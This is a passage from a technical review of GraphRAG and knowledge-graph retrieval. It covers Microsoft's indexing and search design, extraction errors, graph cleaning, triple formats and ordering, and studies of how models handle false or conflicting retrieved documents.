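The software first cuts the documents into passages, which were 600 tokens long in the original experiments. Much as in HippoRAG, a language model lists the entities in each passage and the relations between them, but here it also writes a short description of each one. Entities with exactly the same name become one node, and the system condenses their descriptions into one. Indexing about a million tokens of podcast transcripts with GPT-4 Turbo took 281 minutes and produced 8,564 nodes and 20,691 edges.

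The Leiden algorithm, a clustering method, then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected nodes. It keeps dividing each community until no further split is possible, producing a hierarchy. A language model writes a summary of each community, called a community report, starting with the smallest.

These summaries have a token limit too. The system ranks a community's edges by the total number of connections at their two ends, highest first, and adds descriptions in that order until the prompt is full. If the eight Sydney triples formed one community, the "architect" edge would come first with a total of seven, and the two "country" edges would come last with three each, so Denmark would be among the first facts left out if the prompt filled up. If a larger community exceeds the limit, reports on the smaller communities within it replace some of the detailed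 descriptions, so a high-level report may summarize other reports.

### Global search

Global search answers a question using the community reports at one level of the hierarchy. It shuffles the reports and divides them into batches. The model answers the question from each batch and rates how helpful each answer is, from 0 to 100. The system discards answers rated zero and adds the rest to a final prompt, highest-rated first, until the prompt is full. The model then writes the overall answer from these partial answers.

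Edge and colleagues tested this on podcast transcripts and news articles, with 125 questions about each collection and a language model as judge. The model judged global search more comprehensive than ordinary passage retrieval in 72% to 83% of comparisons, and more diverse in 62% to 82%. Passage retrieval gave more direct answers.

Most of this gain seems to come from reading the whole collection. When Edge and colleagues applied the same batch procedure to the original text, without a graph, the results were nearly as good. Even at favourable levels of the hierarchy, community reports won only 57% of the comparisons with this method on comprehensiveness for the podcasts and 64% for the news. The two approaches did not differ significantly in the number of distinct factual claims per answer. The graph's clearer advantage is that it leaves less text to process, since the top-level podcast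 reports took up 26,657 tokens, compared with about a million for the source text. Edge and colleagues did not compare how often the answers contained invented facts.

### Local search and its token budget

Local search is for questions about specific entities. Microsoft's *Local Search* gives the example "What are the healing properties of chamomile?" According to Bertelsmann's *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*, which follows the process through the code, the system embeds the question and finds the entities whose descriptions are most similar to it. It then collects their relations, the passages that mention them and the reports on their communities.

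GraphRAG ranks each kind of material differently. It keeps entities in order of similarity to the question, and passages mostly follow the order of the entities they mention. It puts relations between two matched entities before relations that lead to other nodes. It ranks reports by the number of passages that mention their matched entities.

The descriptions can save the search a hop. If a passage calls Jørn Utzon a Danish architect born in Copenhagen, his node's description may repeat this. A search that matches his node would then add the answer to the prompt without following the edges to Denmark.

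The default limit is 12,000 tokens. According to Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the software, half of this goes to passages and 15% to community reports, which leaves 35% for entities and relations. Mintlify's *Local search* suggests different shares for specific questions and for questions that need broader context. With the same limit, the three settings divide the prompt as follows:

| Setting | Passages | Community reports | Entities and relations |
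|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 6,000 tokens | 1,800 tokens | 4,200 tokens |
| Specific questions | 7,200 tokens | 2,400 tokens | 2,400 tokens |
| Broader context | 3,600 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 2,400 tokens |

The default setting has room for ten 600-token passages, and the broader setting has room for six. According to Mintlify's *Indexing pipeline*, the default maximum length of a report is 2,000 tokens, and Bertelsmann found that the system includes each report whole or not at all. A report of that length doesn't fit into the default setting's share for reports, while the broader setting has room for three. In the broader setting, reports take space from relations as well as passages. If 20 entity descriptions average 100 tokens each, the default setting leaves 2,200 tokens for relations and the broader setting leaves 400.

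The same fact can appear in a passage, a relation's description and a community report. These may not be independent sources, because the description and the report may both derive from that passage. They also contain a model's interpretation of it. Edge and colleagues illustrate extraction with a passage about NeoChip, a chipmaker that Quantum Systems acquired in 2016 and whose shares have just started trading. In the extracted relation, Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". The passage doesn't say that this ownership ended, and a parent company can keep most of the shares when a subsidiary goes public. The reader can't notice the difference if the original passage doesn't fit into the prompt.

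### How errors enter the graph

As well as invented relations like this one, the graph can contain duplicate entities, because exact name matching misses different names for the same entity. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "LLMs", "LLM", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes", which can all become separate nodes. If one passage names the opera house's architect as "Jørn Utzon" and another states where "Utzon" was born, the graph has two nodes for him, and the path from the opera house to Copenhagen is broken.

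Edge and colleagues consider GraphRAG generally resilient to duplicates, because the clustering usually puts them in the same community. That is plausible when the duplicates share several neighbours. But if one Utzon node is connected only to the opera house and the other only to Copenhagen, the algorithm has little basis for grouping them.

Merging similar names can cause the opposite problem. If the system treated Jørn Utzon and his son Jan as one person, their node would have both men's birthplaces, and the reader could not tell which was Jørn's.

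Relations also go out of date. None of the rankings that Bertelsmann describes uses a date, so an old fact can rank above its correction. Microsoft's *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0* explains that new content can change the communities so much that a large part of the index has to be recomputed, and introduces an update command to deal with this. Until the system rewrites a report, the report can still contain a fact that the newest documents contradict. A false sentence that someone plants in the source text can enter the graph the same way as an honest mistake.

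### Merging entities and deleting triples

Zheng and colleagues tested whether cleaning the graph improves the answers. Their system, DEG-RAG, compares the embeddings of entities and merges the most similar ones. A language model then scores how reasonable each triple is, and the system deletes those with very low scores. The default setting merges away 40% of the entities, whether or not that many are duplicates.

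A language model judged answers from the original and cleaned graphs on four document collections, with 125 questions for each. For local GraphRAG, the cleaned graph won 52.8% to 57.6% of the overall comparisons. For global GraphRAG, it won 50.6% to 52.6%. The cleaned graph came out ahead on all four collections, but with so few questions, a difference of two or three points on any one of them could easily be chance. Cleaning made the graphs much smaller without making the answers noticeably worse, which may be the more useful result.

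In one example, the system merged "Naive Bayes Model" and "Support Vector Machine Model" into "Decision Tree". These are three different machine learning methods, so anything the documents state about one now seems to apply to all three. Zheng and colleagues regard the merges as generally reasonable, and on two of the collections, answers from the cleaned graph did about as well as the originals with 70% of the entities removed. But a judge that looks for comprehensive and varied answers may not notice when such merges make a specific fact wrong.

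The deletion step has a different weakness, which is that the model judges a triple by what it already knows, without seeing the source passage. It gave a low score to a triple that named Michael Scott as a defendant in a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because Michael Scott is a character in the television series *The Office*. It also rejected "Turtle" as a borrower in a financial agreement because turtles don't borrow money. Both names could easily belong to real people or companies in the documents. Such a filter can remove facts the model doesn't already know, which are the ones for which retrieval is most useful.

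### Which design choices matter most

In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of extraction, partition and wording separately. They wrote 384 questions each about 1,500 medical abstracts and 4,051 Wikipedia articles. Human annotators had already marked the triples in both collections, so the researchers could compare automatic extraction with a nearly ideal graph. Their system is simpler than Microsoft's local search. It divides the community reports into chunks of up to 100 tokens and gives GPT-4o the ten chunks most similar to the question.

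With the usual design, GraphRAG did slightly worse than retrieving passages from the documents. A different combination worked much better. It used the hand-annotated triples, made each node and its direct neighbours into a unit, and wrote out each unit with a fixed template. The table shows the effect of replacing parts of this combination. The scores are the percentage of reference answers that appeared in the output, and wrong answers alongside them don't lower the score.

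| Change to the best combination | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini extracts the triples | 28.0 | 21.1 |
| Leiden communities replace the neighbourhoods | 24.4 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini writes the reports | 33.5 | 26.5 |
| All three | 4.8 | 14.5 |

All three choices mattered greatly for the medical questions. On Wikipedia, the extraction method mattered most and the wording made almost no difference. The questions came from the same hand-annotated triples, which favours the graph over passages. This bias should have less effect on the comparison between graph designs, but a fully automatic system would probably still score below 56.7%.

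Extraction errors were common. GPT-4o-mini found 90.2% of the annotated relations in the medical abstracts, but only 38.2% of the relations it extracted there, and 10.8% of those it extracted from Wikipedia, were correct according to the annotations. Smaller models trained specifically for extraction reached about 66% on both. Larger general-purpose models helped only a little. The score on the medical questions was 21.1% when Llama 3.1 70B extracted the triples and wrote the reports, compared with 16.9% for GPT-4o-mini.

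In the Sydney graph, Copenhagen's neighbourhood contains both Utzon and Denmark, so one unit holds the last two steps of the answer path. Treating each triple as its own unit would separate those steps. Nishida and colleagues also tested single triples, which did better than the Leiden communities but worse than the neighbourhoods. They suggest that large communities bury the relevant facts in unrelated material.

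The template lists the entities with their definitions, followed by the relations. Model-written reports read better, but they often omitted important facts or added irrelevant or invented ones. They also took 46 minutes for the medical graph, while the template took less than a second. At least one later tool, GitHub Next's *Repo Mind Light*, leaves out the cluster summaries. It searches a software project's issues with GraphRAG Zero, a newer method from Microsoft Research.

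Nishida and colleagues also combined graph and document chunks in the same prompt. Ranking them together worked about as well as using the graph alone, while reserving half the places for each source did worse. They suggest that fixed shares keep the retriever from choosing the most relevant evidence. Microsoft's local search also uses fixed shares, so it may have the same problem, but Nishida and colleagues did not test it.

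Poor extraction harmed retrieval far more than it harmed answer scores. In the usual design on Wikipedia, replacing the specialised extraction models with GPT-4o-mini lowered the share of needed triples retrieved from 33.0% to 5.6%. The answer score fell only from 18.2% to 14.5%, probably because GPT-4o already knew many of the answers. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) reports the same effect in a small trial.

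They therefore propose checking each stage before looking at the answer. At extraction, one check is whether each triple can be traced to a piece of source text. Other checks cover redundancy and contradictions in the finished graph, and missing entities in the retrieved part. The retrieval checks form a chain of necessary conditions, and the first to fail shows where to look for the fault. The proposal is still mostly theoretical and has been tried only as a proof of concept.

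### GraphRAG and plain retrieval on the same documents

Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, compared GraphRAG with plain retrieval on the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), which tests how well models cope with irrelevant documents, combine facts from several documents, refuse when the answer is missing, and handle false information. Each question came with five retrieved documents. In the plain version, the answering model received the text of these documents. In the GraphRAG versions, GPT-4o-mini first turned them into a graph. The experiment therefore tests the effect of turning documents into a graph, but not GraphRAG's ability to search a large collection.

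The readers were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. One GraphRAG version kept the benchmark's prompt, with small changes to suit the graph, so comparing it with plain retrieval comes closest to isolating the graph's effect. The other three versions also changed the prompt. One used GraphRAG's own prompt, one told the reader to use only the retrieved material, and one let it combine that material with its own knowledge. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last column gives the best result from these three versions. Noise is the proportion of irrelevant documents.

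| Test and reader | Plain text | Graph, similar prompt | Graph, best changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining documents, no noise, GPT-3.5 | 55.0 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Combining documents, 40% noise, GPT-3.5 | 34.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 |
| Combining documents, no noise, GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 79.8 | 87.9 |
| Combining documents, 40% noise, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| False documents, GPT-3.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 24.2 |
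| False documents, GPT-4o-mini | 71.0 | 11.1 | 35.4 |

When GPT-3.5 had to combine documents, most of its improvement came when it was given the graph. But GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, had already organised the material by building that graph. With the graph, GPT-3.5 scored 83.8%, about the same as GPT-4o-mini scored on the plain text. The improvement may therefore come more from GPT-4o-mini's work on the material than from the graph structure.

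GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the graph than with plain retrieval until the prompt changed as well, so its gain came from the prompt. Amamou and colleagues write that the graph with the benchmark's prompt always beat plain retrieval on this task, but their own results for GPT-4o-mini contradict this.

On questions that one document could answer, noise hurt GPT-3.5's performance in every version. GraphRAG with its own prompt held up best, so the graph and the prompt may both have contributed. GPT-4o-mini performed well despite noise when given plain text, and GraphRAG did better than plain text only at the lowest noise level, 20%.

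How often the models refused to answer depended mainly on the prompt. When none of the documents contained the answer, the models refused less often with the graph and the benchmark's prompt than with plain retrieval. They refused more often than with plain retrieval only when the prompt told them to use nothing but the retrieved material. Even then, GPT-4o-mini refused only 42.7% of the questions it should have refused, and GPT-3.5 refused 33%. With GraphRAG's own prompt, GPT-4o-mini refused 12.7%.

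The graph hurt performance most when the documents contained false information. Without any documents, GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of these questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 71% when it received false documents as plain text, and to 11.1% when it received them as a graph with a similar prompt. It detected the errors in 77% of cases with plain text but only 16.2% with the graph. Extraction may remove the wording or context that makes a false statement look suspicious, so that the statement reads as an ordinary fact, but Amamou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

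Letting the model use its own knowledge brought accuracy with the graph back up to 35.4%, half the score for plain text. Telling it to use only the documents reduced accuracy to zero, as expected when the documents are wrong. The prompt that let the model use its own knowledge also raised error detection to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and 94.9% for GPT-3.5. Amamou and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 then corrected 95.7% of the errors it detected, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 24.2% unless they measured the two differently.

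## What changes the answer once the triples are in the prompt

A new retriever usually comes with its own subgraph, triple format and prompt, so it is rarely clear which of these improved the score. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, changed them separately. The study has 16 experiments and 30,841 trials, where a trial is one model's response to one question.

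Canedo built the subgraphs without a retriever, starting from 125 questions about Wikidata, each with a formal query that fetches the answer. Canedo used the query to identify the triples on the answer path, then added facts about nearby entities to bring each subgraph to 50 triples. The models tested were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Each answer gets an F1 score between 0 and 1, based on the words it shares with the reference answer. A second score, faithfulness, is the share of the model's cited triples that were in its prompt.

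Most of the experiments use a strict prompt, which tells the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the triples it used. Some use a permissive prompt, which lets the model combine the facts with its own knowledge and answer in any form.

### Unrelated triples around a complete path

In one experiment, Canedo kept every triple on the answer path and replaced a growing share of the others with triples from another question's subgraph. For the Sydney question, this would keep the three triples that lead to Denmark but might replace the one about Utzon's Pritzker Prize with one about a Korean university. Canedo tested four of the six models this way, always with 50 triples in the prompt.

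| Other triples replaced | F1 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.579 | 0.914 |
| 25% | 0.584 | 0.902 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.893 |
| All | 0.583 | 0.888 |

Replacing all of them changed F1 by +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to +0.031). The models cited irrelevant triples slightly more often, but this did not affect their answers. A model that already knows the answer can ignore a messy prompt, which could have hidden a loss. However, on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph, the change was +0.015, also too small to distinguish from zero.

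Canedo describes this as a fall in precision from 1.00 to 0.51, counting every triple from the question's neighbourhood as relevant. On average, 23 of the 50 triples were on the answer path. If precision is instead the share of triples the question needs, it stayed at about 46%, and the experiment only replaced one kind of distractor with another.

The new distractors were probably easier to ignore than the ones they replaced. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how distracting a passage is by how often a model answers from it when it should decline. When they gave Qwen 2.5 7B one relevant passage among weak distractors, replacing one of those distractors with a highly distracting passage lowered accuracy by about six points. Retrievers returned at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten for more than 60% of the questions.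 A retriever's mistakes on the Sydney question would look more like (Sydney, country, Australia) than like facts about a Korean university.

Canedo's experiment on subgraph size is a better test of plausible distractors, because it compares the answer path alone with the path plus facts from the same neighbourhood. On the 77 questions that all three conditions shared, the path alone scored 0.752, subgraphs of 25 triples scored 0.737 and subgraphs of 50 scored 0.730. None of the differences was statistically significant. The test could still have missed a modest loss, since the interval for going from the path alone to 25 triples runs from −0.075 to +0.029. The path alone had a lower overall score (0.591, against 0.737 for 25 triples and 0.649 for 50), but the conditions covered different questions, and the 25-triple condition had the easiest ones. In a separate experiment on all 125 questions,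 padding the prompt from 50 to 200 triples with facts from other questions raised F1 by 0.007.

Extra triples harmed older and smaller models more, including most of the models that Baek and colleagues tested and Llama 3.1 8B with SubgraphRAG. A small model could still answer wrongly when given a complete path and only a few other triples. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B the path and some neighbouring triples, 20 in all, for one-hop film questions. They sorted its answers into four groups by how the model had processed the triples internally, and the error rate ranged from 5.0% to 22.2% across the groups.

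Canedo recommends retrieving more triples instead of pruning them, since a missing path lowers accuracy far more than extra triples do. The results support this for strong readers, at least when the extra triples don't contradict the path. However, the study tested only complete paths and missing ones, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a system loses when it retrieves two of the three triples it needs.

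### When the path is missing

Canedo removed the path by giving each question the whole subgraph of a different question. The table compares the results with those for the correct subgraph and for no facts.

| Context | Strict prompt | Model may use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |

With the strict prompt, the score fell almost to zero. Canedo attributes this to models declining to answer, which they were instructed to do when the facts were useless.

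When the models could use their own knowledge, replacing the correct subgraph with wrong triples lowered F1 by 0.396, from 0.627 to 0.231. Losing the correct subgraph accounts for 0.328 of that fall, because the models scored 0.299 without any facts. Only the remaining 0.068 could be suppressed memory, meaning answers the models would have given from parametric knowledge without the wrong triples.

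That is about 23% of the score without facts, close to the share that GPT-4o mini lost on WebQSP when its prompt contained useless triples in the SubgraphRAG experiments.

Even the figure of 0.068 is uncertain, because the two scores behind it come from different prompts. The models got the permissive prompt when they were given another question's subgraph, but were told to answer to the best of their knowledge when they were given no facts. The difference in wording could explain some or all of the gap. It may also explain why two of the six models did better with the wrong subgraph than with nothing, since unrelated facts seem unlikely to have helped them. GPT-5 rose from 0.334 to 0.387 and GPT-5 Mini from 0.282 to 0.356. Scores with the wrong subgraph also varied widely, down to 0.027 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

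The score of 0.231 is also a poor guide to how well a system would cope with bad retrieval. With the wrong subgraph, F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could answer unaided and 0.006 on those they could not. A company's private graph holds mostly facts that no model has memorised, so a model would have almost nothing to fall back on. Wrong triples can also be much harder to spot than another question's subgraph. When *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) replaced the correct triples with copies that led to a wrong answer, every method that read the context gave far more wrong answers than right ones.

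### A finding that Canedo withdrew

In Canedo's first comparison, F1 was 0.082 lower on three-hop questions and 0.338 lower on four-hop questions with the correct subgraph than with no facts. This seemed to show that a correct subgraph makes models worse at these questions, but the comparison was flawed, as the table shows.

| Hops | Strict prompt, no facts | Strict prompt, correct subgraph | No restriction, no facts |
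|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

In the original comparison, between the middle and last columns of scores, models with a subgraph had to use only the provided facts, while models without one could answer from memory. When both get the strict prompt, the subgraph raises scores at every depth, by 0.81, 0.52, 0.27 and 0.15. The four-hop gain is measured on 12 questions, seven of which show no benefit, and is not statistically significant.

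The models follow the instruction to use only the provided facts even when there are none. The mistake is easy to make because the instruction seems pointless in that case. Without facts, the models scored 0.035 with the strict prompt and 0.299 without the restriction, the largest effect of any single change in the study. They scored 0.019 with a reworded version of the strict prompt. Canedo suspects that other published evaluations contain the same mistake but has not checked.

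The withdrawal doesn't show that a graph never hurts. When the models could use their own knowledge with or without the subgraph, they scored 0.425 on the four-hop questions with it and 0.545 without it. The wording of the two prompts again differed, but a more likely reason is that many of the "correct" subgraphs were wrong. Only four of the four-hop questions had all their answers in the subgraph. One of the others asks where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, but its subgraph contains facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. The entity linking step chose the wrong Alexander even though the reference query was known in advance.

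The number of hops may not be what makes the long questions hard, either. All the one- and two-hop questions come from one question set, LC-QuAD 2.0, and all the longer ones from another, QALD-10. The sets differ in several ways:

| | LC-QuAD 2.0 | QALD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 82 | 43 |
| Subgraph contains all the answers | 76 | 16 |
| F1 without a graph | 0.231 | 0.427 |
| F1 with the correct subgraph | 0.710 | 0.270 |

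The models could already answer more of the QALD questions without the graph, and the subgraphs contained fewer of the answers. Either difference would reduce the benefit of the graph, even if extra hops were no harder to follow. Also, the hop count is just the number of relations in the formal query. Of the 43 longer questions, 11 are plain chains like the Sydney question, and many of the rest ask for something that meets several conditions at once.

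### What the strict instruction costs when the triples are right

Most working systems retrieve something relevant most of the time, so the practical question is whether to tell the model to use only the retrieved facts. With the correct subgraph, the strict prompt scored 0.579 and the permissive one 0.627, which suggests that the restriction lowers the score slightly. Canedo concludes that the study can't measure this effect.

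The measured effect of the strict prompt depends on how the scoring program finds answers. The program looks for a line that begins with "Answer:", which the strict prompt requires and the permissive prompt doesn't mention. If it finds no such line, it falls back on a second method for reading free text. It needed this fallback for 76 responses, all from models that had a subgraph and the permissive prompt. The strict prompt appears to lower the score by 0.045 with the fallback and raise it by 0.039 without it. Both results are statistically significant and come from the same responses, so running more trials would not settle which is right.

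The strict prompt also makes the model cite its evidence, and this change in format can affect the results by itself. A fair test would use the same response format in both prompts and change only the restriction. When Canedo moved the citations ahead of the answer, faithfulness rose by 0.028 and F1 fell by 0.021. The models picked out relevant triples a little more reliably but didn't draw better conclusions from them.

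Asking the models to reason step by step, following the connections one hop at a time, didn't help either. It lowered F1 by 0.020 on two-hop questions, 0.043 on three-hop and 0.031 on four-hop. Canedo thinks the extra steps compounded errors. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini already reason before they answer, so the instruction may have been redundant for them.

In another experiment, Canedo split each multi-hop question into its steps and gave the model only the triples for the current step, together with its previous answer. On the Sydney question, the model would first name the architect from one triple, then look up his birthplace in another. The model scored 0.520 this way, compared with 0.578 when it was given the whole subgraph. Canedo attributes the lower score to the model losing its overview of the question. An error in the first step also passes to the second, where the right triples can no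 longer correct it. The result doesn't apply to Think-on-Graph, where the model chooses each step itself and still has the earlier triples in its prompt.

### The same triples in different formats

Canedo wrote each subgraph in seven formats. Three of them are short sentences, a table whose columns are separated by vertical bars, and Turtle, a standard notation for publishing graph data. Here are three triples about a university in Seoul:

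| Sentences | Table | Turtle |
|---|---|---|
| Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea. | Sungkyunkwan University \| country \| South Korea | `wdt:P17 wd:Q884; # South Korea` |
| Sungkyunkwan University located in the administrative territorial entity Seoul. | Sungkyunkwan University \| located in admin. territorial entity \| Seoul | `wdt:P131 wd:Q8684; # Seoul` |
| Sungkyunkwan University location Suwon. | Sungkyunkwan University \| location \| Suwon | `wdt:P276 wd:Q20714. # Suwon` |

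Turtle names the university once, above these lines, and uses Wikidata's codes for everything else. For example, P17 means "country". The text after each # is a comment that names the entity.

Five of the formats, including these three, scored between 0.580 and 0.589. The other two, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored 0.503 and 0.495. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the longest format, N-Triples, was among the top five. It takes 2,383 tokens for a 50-triple subgraph, while sentences take 644. Almost all of the difference came from one-hop questions, where the best and worst formats were 0.234 apart, compared with 0.036 on three-hop questions. The cheaper model from each company was more sensitive to the format than the stronger one.

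Canedo attributes the gap to relation names. According to the paper, the top five formats include them, while JSON-LD and RDF/XML give only codes, so the model has to know that P166 means "award received". This is plausible, but the Turtle example also gives only codes for the relations, and Turtle had the highest F1 of all. Unless the full Turtle prompts contained names that the example leaves out, something else must contribute to the gap. Canedo's advice to include readable names is sensible anyway, since it takes little effort. Turtle also had the lowest faithfulness, 0.796 against 0.902 for sentences, so a format can produce good answers but poor citations.

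Earlier studies found much larger effects of format, mostly on questions about the shape of a graph. *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) described computer-generated graphs to Google's PaLM models in nine ways. One task was to say how many connections a node had. With one style of prompt, PaLM 62B answered correctly 75.2% of the time when the text grouped the connections by node, and 13.4% when it described the graph as a social network. Across tasks and prompt styles, the best and worst descriptions were 4.8 to 61.8 points apart. In *Lost in Serialization* (2025), smaller models were still sensitive to format. One task was to find a dominating set, a group of nodes such that every other node is connected to at least one of them. Qwen 7B's accuracy ranged from 21.0% to 37.5%, depending on how the text listed the edges.

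*KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) asked similar questions, but about real facts from Wikidata. Seven models performed tasks such as counting relations and finding shortest paths in subgraphs of 200 edges. Average accuracy was 0.42 with JSON, which groups the facts about each entity, and 0.34 with JSON-LD, which took five times as many tokens as a plain list of triples. Turtle was also near the bottom, at 0.35. Grouping helped with counting, while the plain list was better for finding the node with the most edges, because that node's name appears most often in the list. The best format differed from model to model.

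These tasks require the model to consider many edges at once, so it helps if the text puts the right ones side by side. For the Sydney question, the model needs to find three named facts and connect them, which it can do mostly by matching names in any readable format. A question such as "How many awards has Jørn Utzon won?" is closer to the older tasks, so the format could matter again there. The model also relies less on memory in those older tasks. When Markowitz and colleagues replaced the names of countries with invented ones, overall accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, because the questions were about the edges in the prompt and not about the world.

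Canedo's formats don't include ordinary prose; even the sentences are bare triples with a full stop. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) compared triples with the documents they came from. On one-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 scored 75.48% with triples in random order and 59.16% with the original text. Poulenard and colleagues found the opposite with their cultural questions, probably because the two teams made their triples and questions differently. Dai and colleagues built their questions from hand-annotated triples, so the triples contained every fact a question needed. Poulenard and colleagues extracted their triples automatically and lost some facts.

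### Order and position

Canedo also tested whether putting the path triples first, one after another, helps more than scattering them at random through the prompt. It made almost no difference. Across two formats and all six models, F1 rose by 0.006. With sentences, the format that best preserves the order, it fell by 0.003. A repetition with 200 triples didn't suggest a benefit either.

This seems to contradict a well-known result. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the prompt. The models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20% in the worst case. With 20 or 30 passages, it could fall below the 56.1% that the model scored with no passages.

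Prompt length can't explain why Canedo saw no such effect, because twenty passages of up to 100 tokens come to about 2,000 tokens and 200 triples written as sentences come to roughly 2,600. The models are a more likely reason, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are about two years newer than those Liu and colleagues tested. The distractors also differ. Liu and colleagues chose the passages that looked most relevant without containing the answer, while Canedo padded the 200-triple prompts with facts from unrelated questions.

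The two studies also tested different things. Canedo compared putting the path triples first with scattering them randomly through the prompt. With an average of 23 path triples, a random order almost always leaves some near the beginning or end, whereas Liu and colleagues had only one relevant passage to place. Canedo's result therefore shows that strong models can collect scattered triples, but not that they would notice a single crucial triple in the middle of a long list.

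A model that uses passages in some positions more than others may still gain little from careful ordering. Cuconasu and colleagues found that moving the only relevant passage changed accuracy by up to five points when all the other passages were weak distractors. But with a real retriever's top five passages, none of the arrangements they tried did significantly better than a random order. The retriever tended to rank the most misleading passages near the top along with the relevant ones, so any arrangement that put relevant passages in the better positions put misleading ones there too.

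Whether ranking triples helps depends on the model too. When Dai and colleagues sorted them by relevance to the question, the score of Vicuna 13B, a small open model from 2023, rose from 32.75% to 37.64% on one question set. ChatGPT's score on the same questions fell from 54.03% to 52.29%.

Order still greatly affects how accurately a very small model follows a path through a long prompt. Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to start at one numbered text, follow the references from it to others and report the code at the end. Each text also contained a decoy reference, and the numbers and codes were random, so the model could not answer from memory. For two-hop questions over 128 short texts, about 16,000 tokens in all, accuracy was 94.0% when the texts on the path came first and in the right order, and 37.3% when they came in reverse order about three quarters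 of the way through the prompt.

One possible reason is that models of this type process each word of a prompt using only the words before it. If the triple about Copenhagen comes before the one about Utzon, the model processes it before anything in the prompt connects Copenhagen with the opera house. Retrievers that return whole paths, such as Think-on-Graph and RoG, could list the triples in the helpful order without extra work. SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately, so it would first have to find which triples connect.

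## How often models repeat a wrong document in ClashEval

A knowledge conflict arises when the context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. The Alex Chilton example, in which GPT-3 repeated false facts about the musician's death, was one such case. To judge an answer under conflict, we need to know both whether it follows the context and whether it is true. An answer is faithful if it follows the context, so when the context is false, a faithful answer is false too. (Canedo's faithfulness score was narrower and covered only the cited triples.)

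If someone changes the last triple of the Sydney graph to (Copenhagen, country, Norway), a faithful reader answers Norway, which is wrong. A reader that still answers Denmark is right but not faithful. Both readers would answer Denmark with the original triple, so researchers alter the context to tell them apart.

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes for some web searches, gave a well-known example of a faithful but false answer. One summary advised people whose cheese wouldn't stick to their pizza to add "non-toxic glue" to the sauce. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to what seemed to be an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. According to Google's blog post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, the feature shows only information that top web results support, and some of those results were sarcastic forum posts. Checking the summary against its source would therefore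 not have caught the mistake. Roytburg (2024) reports in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* that the advice later reappeared with a news article about the incident as its source.

A researcher quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong* points out that a post can be relevant to a question and still be wrong. We don't know what the model would have advised without the post, so the incident may not have been a knowledge conflict.

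### Stubborn models and gullible ones

Early experiments suggested that models often ignore the context. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name. In one passage about the First World War, they had the United States declare war on Taiwan instead of Germany, and the model still answered Germany. They used T5 models trained on question answering, and counted only questions that the model got right with the original passage. The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. Otherwise, it gave either the original answer or an unrelated one.

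They measured this stubbornness as the share of original answers among cases where the model gave either the original or the new answer. It was 29.5% on questions from the training set, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in that set. Much of the stubbornness therefore came from training on the same questions. On training questions, the share rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Models trained on less relevant passages also ignored the passage more often. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the share on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

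Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that whether a model follows false evidence depends heavily on how the evidence is written. When they created it by swapping names, as in "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. They then asked ChatGPT to write whole passages supporting a different answer, and tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained two such passages and no opposing evidence, ChatGPT kept its own answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. Google's PaLM 2 had the highest rate, at 15.8%.

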